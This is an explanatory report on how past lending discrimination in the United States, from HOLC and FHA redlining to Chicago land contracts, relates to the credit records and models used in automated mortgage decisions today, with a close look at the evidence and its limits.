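# How past lending discrimination shapes the data behind automated credit decisions

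## How credit records are made and how automated lenders use them

Lenders in the United States routinely use software to judge who may borrow and on what terms. The software uses records of a person's loans and payments, the estimated value of a house, and how earlier loans turned out. For much of the twentieth century, American lenders practiced redlining, refusing or restricting credit in a neighborhood because of who lived there, regardless of the individual applicant's merits. Congress banned racial discrimination in housing, including mortgages, in 1968. It extended the ban to all credit in 1976, when it added race to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974.

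Many people worry that automated lenders inherit past discrimination through their data. In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, a study of machine learning under US fair lending law, Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) warn against repeating the "folk wisdom" of "bias in, bias out" and ask for specific mechanisms instead. Any such mechanism must work through credit records, so it matters who writes them, what they leave out and how long they last.

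### The records behind one mortgage application

A hypothetical buyer wants a $240,000 house in Chicago. She has $24,000 for a down payment and needs to borrow $216,000.

The lender first orders the applicant's credit file, a credit bureau's record of one person's loans, payments and debts in collection. Three private companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep most of these files. They rely on account information that tens of thousands of firms voluntarily send them each month, and the resulting data cover roughly nine in ten US adults, according to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023). The bureaus' software then matches the accounts to people. It sometimes splits one person's accounts across several incomplete files, most often when the person moves a lot or has a common name.

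Because reporting is mostly voluntary, credit files are incomplete. Payday lenders, pawnshops, some subprime auto lenders and most buy-now-pay-later companies seldom report. Most rent payments are missing, and loans from relatives never appear. The files also don't show a person's income or savings.

A formula turns the file into a credit score, a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of falling seriously behind on a debt. The score changes whenever the file changes, and one person has many scores because the two main brands, FICO and VantageScore, each exist in several versions. For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, required scores from a single model, Classic FICO. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the two companies, reports on its page *Credit Scores* (2026) that all approved lenders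 have been free to use VantageScore 4.0 instead since September 2026. The newer model can take rent payments into account if the file includes them.

A separate record covers the house. An appraiser or a computer program estimates its value, largely by comparing it with recent sales nearby. The OCC (2024), the federal regulator of national banks, lists loan underwriting among the uses of such programs. The buyer's loan is 90 percent of the house's value if the estimate is $240,000, but 96 percent if it is $225,000. The lower estimate makes the application look riskier, although nothing about the buyer has changed. The valuation contains no information about her or the reasons for neighborhood prices. The sale price stays in public records, where later appraisers will find it.

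The lender then feeds all of this, along with the buyer's income, debts and savings, into automated underwriting software, which recommends or makes a lending decision. The leading system for US mortgages is Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU). Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the factors the system considers, and the neighborhood is not among them. The factors from the credit file are late payments (how late and how long ago), use of available credit, foreclosures, bankruptcies, recent applications for credit, and non-medical debts in collection. The factors from the rest of the application include the buyer's equity in the house, the cash she will have left after closing, her debts relative to her income, and the type of property.

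Twelve months of rent payments or a year of bank account data can also help some applicants, but few applicants with short histories benefit from the rent rule. *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending* (Schwartz and Threadgill, 2024), a Fannie Mae paper on version 12.0 of the system, reports that about 2 percent of recent applications from people with little or no credit history had enough rent information in their bank data. Counting rent that appears in credit files would have raised the share to about 4.1 percent.

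The system returns a recommendation, such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer with Caution". Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* requires the lender to keep the credit report from the final submission in the loan file. If Fannie Mae buys the loan, the borrower's later payments can be added to the data used to develop future versions of the software.

The last record is one that mortgage lenders make for the government. Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) in 1975 in response to redlining, and the mortgage application records that lenders must report under it are called HMDA data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule, *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data*, covers applications that a lender receives as well as loans that it makes or buys, so the data include refusals. An entry gives the applicant's race, sex, age and income, the loan amount, the property's value and census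 tract, the debt-to-income ratio, and the lender's decision.

The public HMDA data omit names, home addresses and credit scores, and small lenders need not report at all. Martinez explains in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, which describes the method behind an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, that lenders report credit scores but the government withholds them, citing privacy. When Martinez found racial gaps in denials among otherwise similar applicants, lending groups replied that credit scores and histories could explain the gaps. HMDA data also do not record whether borrowers later repaid, so on their own they cannot show whether a refusal was a mistake.

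Mortgage lending records do not drop off after a few years, as late payments do on a credit report. When the FFIEC (2026), the council of federal bank regulators, published the 2025 records of 4,782 institutions, it also released loan-level files for 2022 and 2024. Car loans and credit cards have no comparable source because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race outside the mortgage market.

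### How a scoring model is trained

To build a credit score, a developer takes past borrowers' credit files as they stood on a chosen date and looks up what happened to each borrower over the following 24 months. The developer usually records whether the borrower became delinquent, meaning at least 90 days behind on a debt. The inputs from the file are payment history, the amount owed, the share of available credit in use, the age and variety of the accounts, and recent applications for new credit.

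The standard method is logistic regression. If *p* is the probability of delinquency and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the inputs, the model takes the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

and training consists of finding the weights *b* that best fit the outcomes in the sample. The scoring company then flips the direction, so that a higher number means less risk, and stretches the result onto a scale that typically runs from 300 to 850.

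Because the scale follows the logarithm of the odds, a given number of points always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but its effect on risk depends on the starting score. Suppose that 40 points double the odds of staying current, and that those odds are 4 to 1 at a score of 600. The risk of delinquency is then 20 percent at 600 and about 11 percent at 640, but about 3 percent at 720 and about 1.5 percent at 760. A mark on the file that lowers a score by 40 points therefore raises predicted risk by far more percentage points for someone with a low score.

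A credit scoring system may not use race as an input. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the official commentary on the equal credit opportunity rules, allows age as the only protected trait in a scoring system, and only if the system meets a standard of statistical soundness and does not count old age against an applicant. The lender must also recheck the system periodically against its own data. The standard, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), requires in part that the data come from applicants who sought credit "within a reasonable preceding period of time". A lender that trained such a system on loans from several decades ago would have trouble meeting this requirement.

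Schwartz and Threadgill describe how Fannie Mae added a large amount of recent loan performance data for version 12.0, including data on loans affected by the COVID pandemic. They report a 14 percent improvement in how well the new version ranked loans that later went bad above loans that did not, and an improvement of about 4.5 times in how closely its predicted rate of trouble matched the actual rate.

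To turn a predicted risk of default into a decision, someone has to choose the level of risk at which approval stops. Suppose a lender gains $5,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $45,000 on one that fails. If *p* is the probability of failure, the lender breaks even when (1 − *p*) × 5,000 = *p* × 45,000, which gives *p* = 10 percent, and it profits on average from any applicant below that. Lenders also change the cutoff for other reasons. Fannie Mae adjusted its system in April 2020, with more effect on applicants with weaker credit histories. It adjusted the system again in 2022 and 2023 as it grew worried about the housing market, and removed some of the restrictions with version 12.0, so the same application could have received different decisions in different years.

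Models of this kind try to predict repayment, but they can learn only from people who received loans, a problem statisticians call selective labels. A lender can also train a model to predict what its own staff decided in the past. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges a case of this in the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the student lender Earnest. Earnest's early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, with variables and weights that people chose because they thought they would predict default. Until 2018, underwriters could override its recommendations with no written policy on when to do so, for example by offering better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, in part or in whole, to replicate those earlier decisions. Earnest denies the allegations but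 agreed to pay $2.5 million.

When a model is trained to imitate past lending decisions, every past refusal counts as correct. If loan officers turned away sound applicants because of race, a model that fits their decisions more closely will repeat the discrimination more exactly. A model trained to predict repayment learns from what borrowers did, so if people whom loan officers distrusted went on to pay their debts, those payments count in their favor. Past discrimination can still affect such a model less directly, through its inputs, through circumstances that make repayment harder, and through who got a loan to repay.

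### How long old debts stay on file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, limits how long a credit bureau may report negative information. A bureau must drop most negative items from its reports after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. If a debt went to a collector or the lender wrote it off, the seven years begin 180 days after the start of the delinquency that led to the collection or write-off. For example, if a borrower stopped paying in January 2020, the item would come off the report around July 2027. Court judgments can stay on a report for more than seven years if the statute of limitations is longer.

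The limits on reporting old information do not apply to a credit report for a transaction of $150,000 or more, a threshold that Congress raised from $50,000 in 1996 and has not changed since. The Chicago buyer's $216,000 home loan is above that threshold, so the statute would not stop a bureau from reporting a default of hers from fifteen years ago. The seven-year rule alone therefore does not show that old records disappear.

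The credit file of a person who applies for a mortgage today contains no payment records from the 1930s or 1950s. Someone who took out a first mortgage at 25 in 1955 would be 96 in 2026, and a borrower of the 1930s would be well over 100. The standard account record holds up to 84 months of payment status. According to FHFA, the more detailed monthly history of balances and payments is reliably available from all three bureaus only from April 2013. In the 1950s and 1960s, as Kumar and colleagues recount, individual loan officers judged applicants for themselves, and few lenders used numerical scoring systematically.

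### Two senses of "inherit"

The claim that automated lenders inherit past discrimination can therefore mean two things. The first is that a computer now reads the record of an earlier biased decision. This can happen over a few years, as in the allegation against Earnest, but credit files do not preserve such records for seventy years.

In the second sense, old conditions generate new data. Suppose the Chicago buyer's parents could give her another $24,000. Her loan would shrink to $192,000, or 80 percent of the price, and Desktop Underwriter would treat it as less risky. Their ability to help may depend on whether their own parents could buy a house with a bank loan and see it gain value. The lender's record of her down payment is nevertheless new and accurate. A parent with a long-standing credit card can also help a child start a credit history by adding the child to the account. Home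 prices may still be lower in neighborhoods where lenders once refused to lend, and today's valuations reflect those prices. Deleting old records or correcting errors does not remove these effects, because the records involved can be new and accurate.

It is this second sense that needs testing, and it amounts to a chain of four claims:

1. Discrimination changed conditions, such as family wealth, neighborhoods and house prices.
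2. Those conditions changed the records that lenders use.
3. The records changed what models predict.
4. The predictions change lenders' decisions.

Each link between past discrimination and an automated credit decision needs its own evidence. A neighborhood that lenders avoided may already have been poor, in which case redlining explains less of its present condition than one might infer from a map. A family may have suffered losses that do not appear in a grandchild's credit file. Two applicants' records may differ in ways that do not affect the prediction. For example, Desktop Underwriter does not use medical debts in collection. A higher predicted risk also may not change the decision. With a cutoff of 10 percent, an applicant whose estimated risk rises from 3 to 5 percent still gets the loan, though perhaps at a higher price, while one whose risk rises from 9 to 11 percent does not.

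## What redlining was and which later effects can be traced to it

Many people associate redlining with maps from the 1930s on which a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), shaded in red the neighborhoods it considered riskiest. Another agency, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), decided which mortgages the government would insure, and private lenders decided whom to lend to. All of them rated Black neighborhoods lower, but they had different powers over credit, and researchers know more about the lasting effects of some of these institutions than of others.

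### Who restricted credit

Congress created HOLC in 1933 to help homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages during the Depression. HOLC bought the mortgages from private lenders and gave the borrowers easier terms. It stopped lending in June 1936, after refinancing nearly one in five homeowners with a mortgage, according to *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021). Its staff began the mapping project only in August 1935, when HOLC had already made about 90 percent of its loans. HOLC wanted the maps to judge the risk of the mortgages it held and to manage the sale of houses it had foreclosed on.

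The FHA, founded in 1934, insured private mortgage lenders against default but made no mortgage loans itself. In return for the insurance, lenders had to offer lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller down payments. By 1940 the FHA insured 13 percent of the mortgage debt on homes for one to four families. Lenders could still make loans that the FHA would not insure, but buyers could expect worse terms.

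The FHA's rules on race were explicit. Its staff rated a property's location partly on "protection from adverse influences", which counted for 20 percent of the location rating, according to the online history *perpetual and binding forever*. Adverse influences included business districts spreading toward the house and Black neighbors. In its *Underwriting Manual* (1936), the FHA told staff not to treat a location as adequately protected if adjacent blocks had altogether different deed restrictions, especially on building types and the race of occupants. In another section, it told them to look for "incompatible racial and social groups" nearby and predict whether those groups would move in. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, obtained a copy after months of investigating why applicants were being rejected, according to Black Quotidian, a digital history of African American newspapers.

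Private discrimination was older than either agency, and federal officials took many of their ideas from the real estate business. In 1933 Homer Hoyt, who later became the FHA's principal housing economist, published a ranking of racial and ethnic groups by their supposed effect on Chicago home values. Markley reproduces the ranking in *City Survey Program*. HOLC's staff described the lowest-graded areas as places where some lenders "may refuse to make loans", so they were partly recording what lenders already did.

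Federal rules then affected private decisions. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2017) describes how the NAACP learned in the late 1930s that lenders around New York City seemed to be rejecting loans because they anticipated the FHA's policy. Savings and loan associations shared the FHA's prejudices about property values, but they kept lending to people and neighborhoods that the FHA excluded, and adjusted down payments and loan lengths to the risks they saw. Other buyers used land contracts, paying the seller in installments and receiving the deed only after the last payment. The historian Robert Gioielli has warned that blaming federal mapmakers can hide how fully local businesses supported segregation, a point that Brown (2023) discusses in *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story*.

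### How race entered the grades

HOLC mapped 239 cities between 1935 and 1940 with the help of thousands of local brokers and appraisers. It gave each neighborhood one of four grades, A ("Best", green), B ("Still Desirable", blue), C ("Definitely Declining", yellow) or D ("Hazardous", red). The grades reflected the age, condition and price of the housing, and the race, ethnicity and immigration status of the residents. One sign of a C area was "infiltration of a lower grade population", and in a D area such changes had "already happened".

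Race alone could decide an area's grade. In Tacoma, Washington, a surveyor wrote that an area graded D might have counted as "low yellow" (yellow meant a C grade) without its Black residents and "low class Foreign families". About 2 percent of its residents were Black.

Most people in the areas HOLC graded D were not Black. In 1930, before the grading, Black residents made up 14.6 percent of the population in these areas and 1.5 percent in areas later graded C (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder 2021). Fishback and colleagues report that almost all Black residents of the mapped cities lived in D areas, as did about half of white residents in the major cities. A D grade used today as a proxy for racial exclusion therefore also reflects poverty and poor housing in many white neighborhoods.

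### The trouble with comparing red and green areas

Red areas fared worse than green ones in later decades, but they were already worse off when HOLC graded them. In 1930, 64 percent of households owned their home in areas later graded A (green), against 29 percent in areas later graded D (red). Price Fishback, Jessica LaVoice, Allison Shertzer and Randall Walsh found in *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (NBER, 2021) that Black households were concentrated in distressed parts of northern cities years before HOLC drew its maps. Later differences between red and green areas could therefore come from the grades or from whatever led appraisers to assign them.

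Aaronson and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing quarter-mile-wide strips on each side of boundaries in HOLC maps of 149 cities. People in the two strips have access to much the same jobs, shops and transport. The researchers followed the strips through census data from 1910 to 2010.

Even these close neighbors differed before the maps existed. Where D areas met C areas, the Black share of residents was 2.5 percentage points higher on the D side in 1910 and 6.2 points higher in 1930. Because the gap was already growing, the researchers could not simply assume that the maps caused later widening.

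They therefore built a comparison group of imaginary boundaries. They laid a half-mile grid over each city, discarded the lines that overlapped with HOLC's boundaries, and randomly labeled one side of each remaining line as "riskier". They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability *p* that a line was a real HOLC boundary, given the differences between its two sides in characteristics such as race, homeownership, rents and house values. They gave each imaginary line a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a line with *p* = 0.5 had a weight of 1 and a line with *p* = 0.1 had a weight of 1/9. After this weighting, the gaps across the imaginary boundaries in 1930 were nearly the same as those across the real ones.

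If *G* is the gap between the two sides, the estimated effect in year *t* is

(*G*ₜ − *G*₁₉₃₀ at real boundaries) − (*G*ₜ − *G*₁₉₃₀ at imaginary boundaries).

By 1970, the gap in the Black share of residents at real D–C boundaries had grown from 6.2 to 11.3 percentage points. At the imaginary boundaries, it had fallen from 5.3 to −0.7 points. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, 5.1 − (−6.0) = 11.1 percentage points.

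More than half of that figure comes from gaps closing at the imaginary boundaries. The estimate therefore assumes that the real gaps would also have closed if HOLC had drawn no maps, which is not certain. The weighting favors imaginary boundaries that happened to have a gap, and some of those gaps are temporary, whereas appraisers may have drawn lines where they saw lasting differences. The assumption is riskier for house values and rents, which the researchers could match only in 1930, than for race and homeownership, which they could match in three censuses.

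Aaronson and colleagues ran a second test without using the imaginary lines as a comparison group. Mapmakers sometimes had to close off a shape on the map and may have picked a convenient street even though both sides were alike. The researchers therefore selected the half of the real boundaries that their model rated least likely to be boundaries. Across the D–C boundaries in this group, the racial gap was 0.7 points in 1930, rose to 9.1 in 1970 and fell to 1.6 in 2010. This is better evidence that the line itself mattered, although appraisers may still have noticed things that the census did not record.

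### How large the gaps were and how long they lasted

The table gives the gaps that Aaronson and colleagues found across the real boundaries. House values are in log points, which are close to percentages when the gap is small.

| Outcome | D side compared with C side | C side compared with B side |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of residents | 6.2 points higher in 1930, 11.3 in 1970, 3.4 in 2010 | Almost equal in 1930, over 8 points higher in 1970, about 2 in 2010 |
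| Homeownership | 3 to 4 points lower until 1980, then 1 to 2 | About 5.5 points lower in 1950, 7 to 8 from 1990 to 2010 |
| House values | 16 log points lower in 1930, 27 in 1980, 2.6 in 2010 | 7.5 log points lower in 2010 |

The differences between yellow (C) and blue (B) areas lasted longest, though most accounts of redlining ignore them. One possible reason is that the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which pushed banks to lend in low- and moderate-income areas, helped red (D) areas more than yellow ones. Developers may also have rebuilt red areas sooner. The size of the yellow–blue gap is less certain than its existence, since the 2010 homeownership gap was half as large, at 3.5 points, along the least likely boundaries.

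Aaronson and colleagues propose that scarce credit lowered demand for houses and therefore prices. When a house is worth less than it would cost to rebuild, its owner has little reason to maintain it. The evidence on housing fits this account. Aaronson and colleagues report that Krimmel (2017) found a 20 percent fall in the number of housing units in D areas relative to adjacent C areas between 1940 and 1970.

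For 1950 to 1980, when the effects were largest, the researchers had data only for census tracts. Tracts often extend well beyond a quarter-mile strip, so the figures for those decades partly describe the wider neighborhoods. When the researchers used tracts for every year, the gaps still rose after 1940 and shrank after 1980, so the change in data probably did not produce the whole pattern.

HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people. In a separate test that does not rely on boundaries within cities, Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities just above that size with 26 unmapped cities just below it. Between 1930 and 1980, homeownership rose from 48 to 55 percent in the mapped cities and from 46 to 58 percent in the unmapped ones, so the mapped cities gained 5 points less. The researchers found no similar gap around a population of 25,000, where HOLC's rule did not change.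 The sample is small, however, and provides little evidence about Chicago or New York.

Across whole neighborhoods, the researchers attribute to the maps about 40 percent of the gap in house values between D- and C-graded areas from 1950 to 1980, and 15 to 30 percent of the gaps in homeownership and Black population share. After 1980 the maps account for 0 to 20 percent of each gap, so most of the difference between these neighborhoods in recent data must have other causes, which can include discrimination that did not follow HOLC's lines.

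The evidence on credit scores is more limited. In the February 2019 revision of their working paper, Aaronson and colleagues found that average scores in 2016 were 8.0 points lower on the D side of D–C boundaries and 9.4 points lower on the C side of C–B boundaries. The published article does not include these estimates in its results. Credit scores did not exist in 1930, so the researchers could not subtract any earlier gap.

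Even if the maps caused the whole difference, it would be small for most borrowers. On the hypothetical scale used earlier, 40 points double the odds of staying current. Losing 8 points on that scale raises the risk of delinquency from about 3.0 to 3.5 percent for a person with a score of 720, and from 20 to about 22 percent for a person with a score of 600. Only applicants near a lender's cutoff would be denied because of a change that small.

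### The case against the maps

HOLC's maps could change lending only if someone used them. Fishback and colleagues consider the evidence that private lenders saw the maps in the 1930s "extremely weak". The historian Amy Hillier found that HOLC's parent agency allowed only 50 to 60 copies of each map. Other historians reply that the information could have spread without the maps, since local professionals had supplied much of it. For example, 8 of the 14 people who reviewed the Cleveland map worked for local lenders or appraisers. Aaronson and colleagues concede that we will probably never know how many lenders used the maps.

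Fishback and colleagues looked instead at where the two federal agencies made or insured loans. The FHA had destroyed its records of where it insured loans, so they used county mortgage records in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. They found more than 16,000 loans, covering every HOLC loan from 1933 to 1936 and every FHA-insured loan from 1935 to early 1940, and matched the borrowers to the census.

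Before HOLC drew its maps, it lent throughout each city, including in the areas it later colored red, and the Black share of its borrowers was close to the Black share of homeowners. The FHA largely avoided Black and low-income urban neighborhoods from the start, and its lending pattern changed little after the maps were drawn. In Baltimore, only 25 Black households received FHA-insured loans, while HOLC made hundreds of loans to Black borrowers, according to the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022). Many of the 25 lived in Morgan Park, a new and prosperous Black suburb whose covenants barred white occupants, which is consistent with FHA rules that favored new housing and segregated neighborhoods.

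The FHA also had little need for HOLC's work. By the end of 1935, government surveys had produced block-by-block housing data for more than 150 cities. HOLC gave the FHA three or four copies of its finished maps sometime between 1937 and 1940, and Price Fishback and colleagues think the FHA used them mainly to check its own research or fill gaps. Fishback told the magazine Governing that HOLC's maps are "the wrong set of maps" for anyone who wants to measure federal influence.

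Baltimore's lending records leave it unclear whether HOLC's map of the city affected lending. In their working paper, Aaronson and colleagues found that mortgage lending followed similar trends in B, C and D areas until HOLC drew the map in 1937. Lending then grew in B areas but stayed flat in C and D areas. FHA-insured loans in D areas fell from 18 in 1937 to none in 1940. The map may have caused that drop, but 18 loans were already a small fraction of the FHA's business in the city. If the FHA had excluded these areas from the beginning, it could have stopped making its few exceptions for some other reason.

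Both teams agree that redlining happened and that the FHA discriminated. They disagree about whether HOLC's maps made anything worse, partly because of what a boundary comparison can measure. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that where HOLC and the FHA drew the same line, their estimates combine the effects of both. In Chicago, one of the few cities with a surviving FHA map, the two agencies gave the same grade to areas containing about 82 percent of the population, so an effect at a HOLC boundary there could be mostly due to the FHA.

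The city comparison is harder to explain this way, because the FHA's national rules applied to cities both above and below HOLC's population cutoff. It is the best evidence that the maps had some effect of their own. The loan records are the main reason to doubt that the maps had this effect by changing how federal agencies lent in the 1930s. Those records cover only three cities and end in 1940, so they cannot rule out a later influence on private lenders.

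*Federal 'redlining' maps* (Markley, 2024) calls the two camps "HOLC Culpablism" and "HOLC Scepticism" and finds both too narrow. Markley suggests on a research page that the maps are more useful as a guide to how the real estate industry thought about race and value. Hillier explains in *One Agency's Maps Are Known for Documenting Redlining* that a 2025 article by Swope, Markley, Whittaker and Hillier likewise argues that the pursuit of profit in the housing market shaped the maps, not the reverse.

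If they are right, the boundary estimates are a poor measure of discriminatory lending as a whole. If lenders refused Black applicants equally on both sides of a HOLC line, for example, both sides would suffer but a comparison would show no gap. The estimates could therefore overstate the effect of HOLC's maps while understating the total effect of redlining. Nobody has a comparable national estimate for the FHA, because so few of its maps and location records survive.

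### Old grades and mortgages today

The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), a nonprofit focused on underserved communities, argues that the old grades still matter for mortgage lending. In its analysis of Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) data from 1991 and 2021, areas graded "Best" received 2.5 times as many loans as areas graded "Hazardous", according to WJLA's *Historic redlining continues to color mortgage odds, wealth opportunities today* (2026). A disparity remained after NCRC accounted for vacancy, owner-occupancy and the age of the housing. In *Starved!*, NCRC describes low-graded areas as still "starved" of home and business loans.

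This result shows an association between old grades and present lending, but not that the grades caused the difference, because NCRC compared whole neighborhoods at opposite ends of HOLC's scale, which already differed greatly in 1930. The three adjustments also leave out applicants' incomes, debts and credit histories. A neighborhood may have few loans because lenders refused many applications, few people applied, or few houses came up for sale. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare similar applicants on both sides of an old boundary and account for differences that predate it.

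The old grades have also become a less reliable guide to present conditions. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog (2021), D areas had the lowest typical home values until 1990, after which gentrification closed the gap. A newcomer who buys an expensive house in a former D area may have a long credit history and wealthy parents. A family that lenders turned away there in 1950 may have left decades ago, so a study of current residents would miss that family's grandchildren.

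## What discrimination left on and off the record in Chicago and Milwaukee

Some families that lenders turned away in 1950 bought houses anyway. In Chicago, Black families often bought from speculators on land contracts. Sellers did not have to record these sales, so researchers have reconstructed them largely from old lawsuit papers. In Milwaukee, a long court case concerned homeowners insurance, which mortgage lenders usually require. The public lending figures people now use to look for redlining began only in the 1970s, partly because Chicago residents demanded them.

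### How a land contract worked

*The Plunder of Black Wealth in Chicago* (George, Hendley and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a house that a speculator bought for $12,000 and resold on contract to a Black buyer, days or weeks later, for $22,000. Such speculators were often real estate agents who had frightened white owners into selling quickly by warning that Black families were about to move in. A speculator might have borrowed the money for the purchase from a savings and loan association that refused mortgages to Black buyers.

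The buyer made a down payment and paid monthly installments with interest. She also paid for property taxes, insurance and repairs, as an owner would. Nobody had to inspect or appraise the house before she signed. The seller kept the deed and could keep borrowing against the house while she lived in it. As a result, some buyers made every payment and then found that other people had claims on their title. If she missed a single payment, the seller could evict her, keep everything she had paid, and sell the house on contract to someone else.

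The table compares the contract with an FHA-insured mortgage on the same house. The terms are hypothetical but fall within the ranges that George and colleagues report. The contract buyer pays 7 percent interest and the mortgage borrower pays 5.75 percent, which the researchers cite as the legal maximum for FHA loans. Both have 20 years to pay.

| | Land contract | FHA-insured mortgage |
|---|---|---|
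| Price | $22,000 | $12,000 |
| Down payment | $1,700 | $360 |
| Monthly payment | $157 | $82 |
| Total paid after five years | $11,140 | $5,260 |
| Still owed after five years | $17,510 | $9,840 |
| Equity if the house is worth $12,000 | None | $2,160 |

After five years the contract buyer has paid more than twice as much as the mortgage borrower and owns nothing. Even if the law had treated her as an owner, she would owe about $5,500 more than the speculator paid for the house. If both buyers then lost their jobs, the mortgage borrower could sell, pay off the loan and keep what was left, while the contract buyer would lose the whole $11,140 she had paid.

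In the late 1960s, contract buyers on Chicago's West and South Sides formed the Contract Buyers League, withheld their payments, and brought two federal lawsuits. Both suits failed, and sellers evicted 50 of the buyers, but more than 400 others renegotiated their contracts on fairer terms. The League's lawyers had placed newspaper advertisements asking contract buyers to come forward with their paperwork. The court records fill 73 boxes at the National Archives.

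### Estimating what the contracts cost

George and colleagues searched those boxes and the county's deed records and found 3,027 properties sold on contract. They could analyze 1,422 of them, after filling in missing terms such as down payments with cautious estimates. On average, sellers charged 84 percent more than they had paid. The researchers also calculated what each buyer would have spent on an FHA-insured mortgage at the price the speculator paid. The contracts cost an average of $71,727 more per home, in 2019 dollars.

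They then multiplied to get a total for the city:

$71,727 × 60,100 homes × the share of homes sold on contract.

The loss comes to $3.2 billion if the share was 75 percent and $4.1 billion if it was 95 percent, although the report's text gives the upper figure as $4.0 billion.

Every number in that multiplication is uncertain. The report describes the 60,100 as homes bought by Black families between 1950 and 1970, but the researchers calculated it from the increase in homes that Black residents owned and lived in over that period, not from a count of sales. They used figures for all nonwhite residents in 1950 and included only the parts of the city where the number rose. This method would count a house that a speculator sold on contract three times at most once, and it might miss a family evicted in 1958.

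The researchers had to assume what share of homes were sold on contract because no complete record existed. A city commission found in 1962 that Black buyers used contracts for 88 percent of their purchases, but it looked at only 33 properties on four blocks in the Englewood neighborhood. Dempsey Travis, who founded an association of Black realtors, put the share at 75 percent, and some people involved in the League thought it was above 90 percent. The researchers ran the calculation at 75, 85 and 95 percent.

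The estimated loss per home treats the speculator's purchase price as the fair price, but according to the report, speculators pressured white owners to sell below market value. If the $12,000 house was worth $14,000, the markup over its fair price was 57 percent instead of 83 percent. Any money the speculator spent on repairs would lower the markup further. The sample may also overrepresent bad deals, since buyers with the worst terms had the most reason to answer a lawyer's advertisement.

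Other choices make the estimate too low. The researchers gave their hypothetical mortgages a 30-year term, which raises the total interest and so narrows the cost gap between them and the contracts. They left out inflated insurance premiums and assumed that every buyer finished paying, because the courts had not kept eviction records. Sellers took back 5.43 percent of the homes in the sample for missed payments, and the researchers suspect that the real rate was much higher.

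The total is a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate. The evidence for a large markup is much stronger because several people measured it separately. The 1962 commission found an average markup of 73 percent. Lynne Sagalyn, who studied 300 Chicago contracts from 1956 to 1968, found 69 percent even after allowing for sellers' repair costs. The appraiser Joseph Nowicki looked at nearly 50 properties in Lawndale, on the West Side, and found markups of 116 to 175 percent.

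### What a mortgage would have left behind

A family that bought the same house with a bank mortgage would have come away with several things that a contract did not provide:

- Equity. Each mortgage payment reduced the debt, and any rise in the house's value belonged to the borrower.
- A recorded title. The borrower received the deed at the time of purchase and could sell the house, borrow against it to fix the roof, or leave it to her children.
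- A repayment history. The bank had a record of her payments, which she could show to the next lender. A contract buyer might pay a speculator on time for fifteen years without any bank knowing.

The missing repayment history hurt buyers at the time, but it leaves no gap in applicants' credit files today because no one's file goes back that far. Equity is a more plausible link to the present, because parents can pass it on to children, who can use it for a down payment. Contracts delayed equity even for buyers who eventually received the deed. George and colleagues estimate that the inflated price added an average of 9.1 years of payments for existing houses, as opposed to newly built ones.

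No one knows how much of the loss still affects the buyers' grandchildren. The researchers measured what buyers overpaid and did not follow their descendants. Had they not overpaid, some families would have spent the money, and others might have bought houses that later lost value. To connect the contracts to lending today, someone would have to trace the buyers' families and compare their wealth and credit with those of similar families who had mortgages.

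### Chicago's campaign to see the lending figures

While speculators sold homes on contract, many banks and savings and loan associations withdrew from the same neighborhoods. When Black families first moved into a white neighborhood of modest means, savings and loans cut back their lending there while keeping the residents' deposits, according to a South Side Weekly review of a history of the period. Local banks demanded larger down payments. Residents could tell that their neighbors were having trouble getting loans but could not show a pattern without the lenders' figures.

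Marchiel's history *After Redlining* traces the campaign for mortgage lending data to a multiracial coalition on Chicago's West Side. Its best-known leader was Gale Cincotta, an activist from the Austin neighborhood. In 1972, a regional official of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) told Cincotta and the organizer Shel Trapp that he had no power to grant their demands. They responded by founding a national group, National People's Action, and its members asked at their first conference for banks to disclose where they made mortgage loans, according to Affordable Housing Finance's *The Street Fighter*. The group started a newsletter named *Disclosure* in 1974.

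Illinois acted before Congress. In *Happy 50th Birthday, You Ol’ Home Mortgage Disclosure Act!*, Katsaros recalls directing a state commission that brought lenders and community groups together in 1974 and 1975. Its work led to two Illinois laws against redlining, which Katsaros describes as the first such state laws. An aide to Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin called to ask what the commission would recommend, and Katsaros told him the first priority was a federal law requiring lenders to disclose their mortgages by zip code.

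Proxmire held a hearing in May 1975. Wysocki, founding editor of the newsletter *Disclosure*, recounts in its pages that more than 150 community leaders from 30 cities attended, and that people from Chicago, Milwaukee and elsewhere testified. The Senate passed its version of the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) that September, and the House passed its own in October. The law aimed to curb lending discrimination, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Lending Practices to Reduce Discrimination*.

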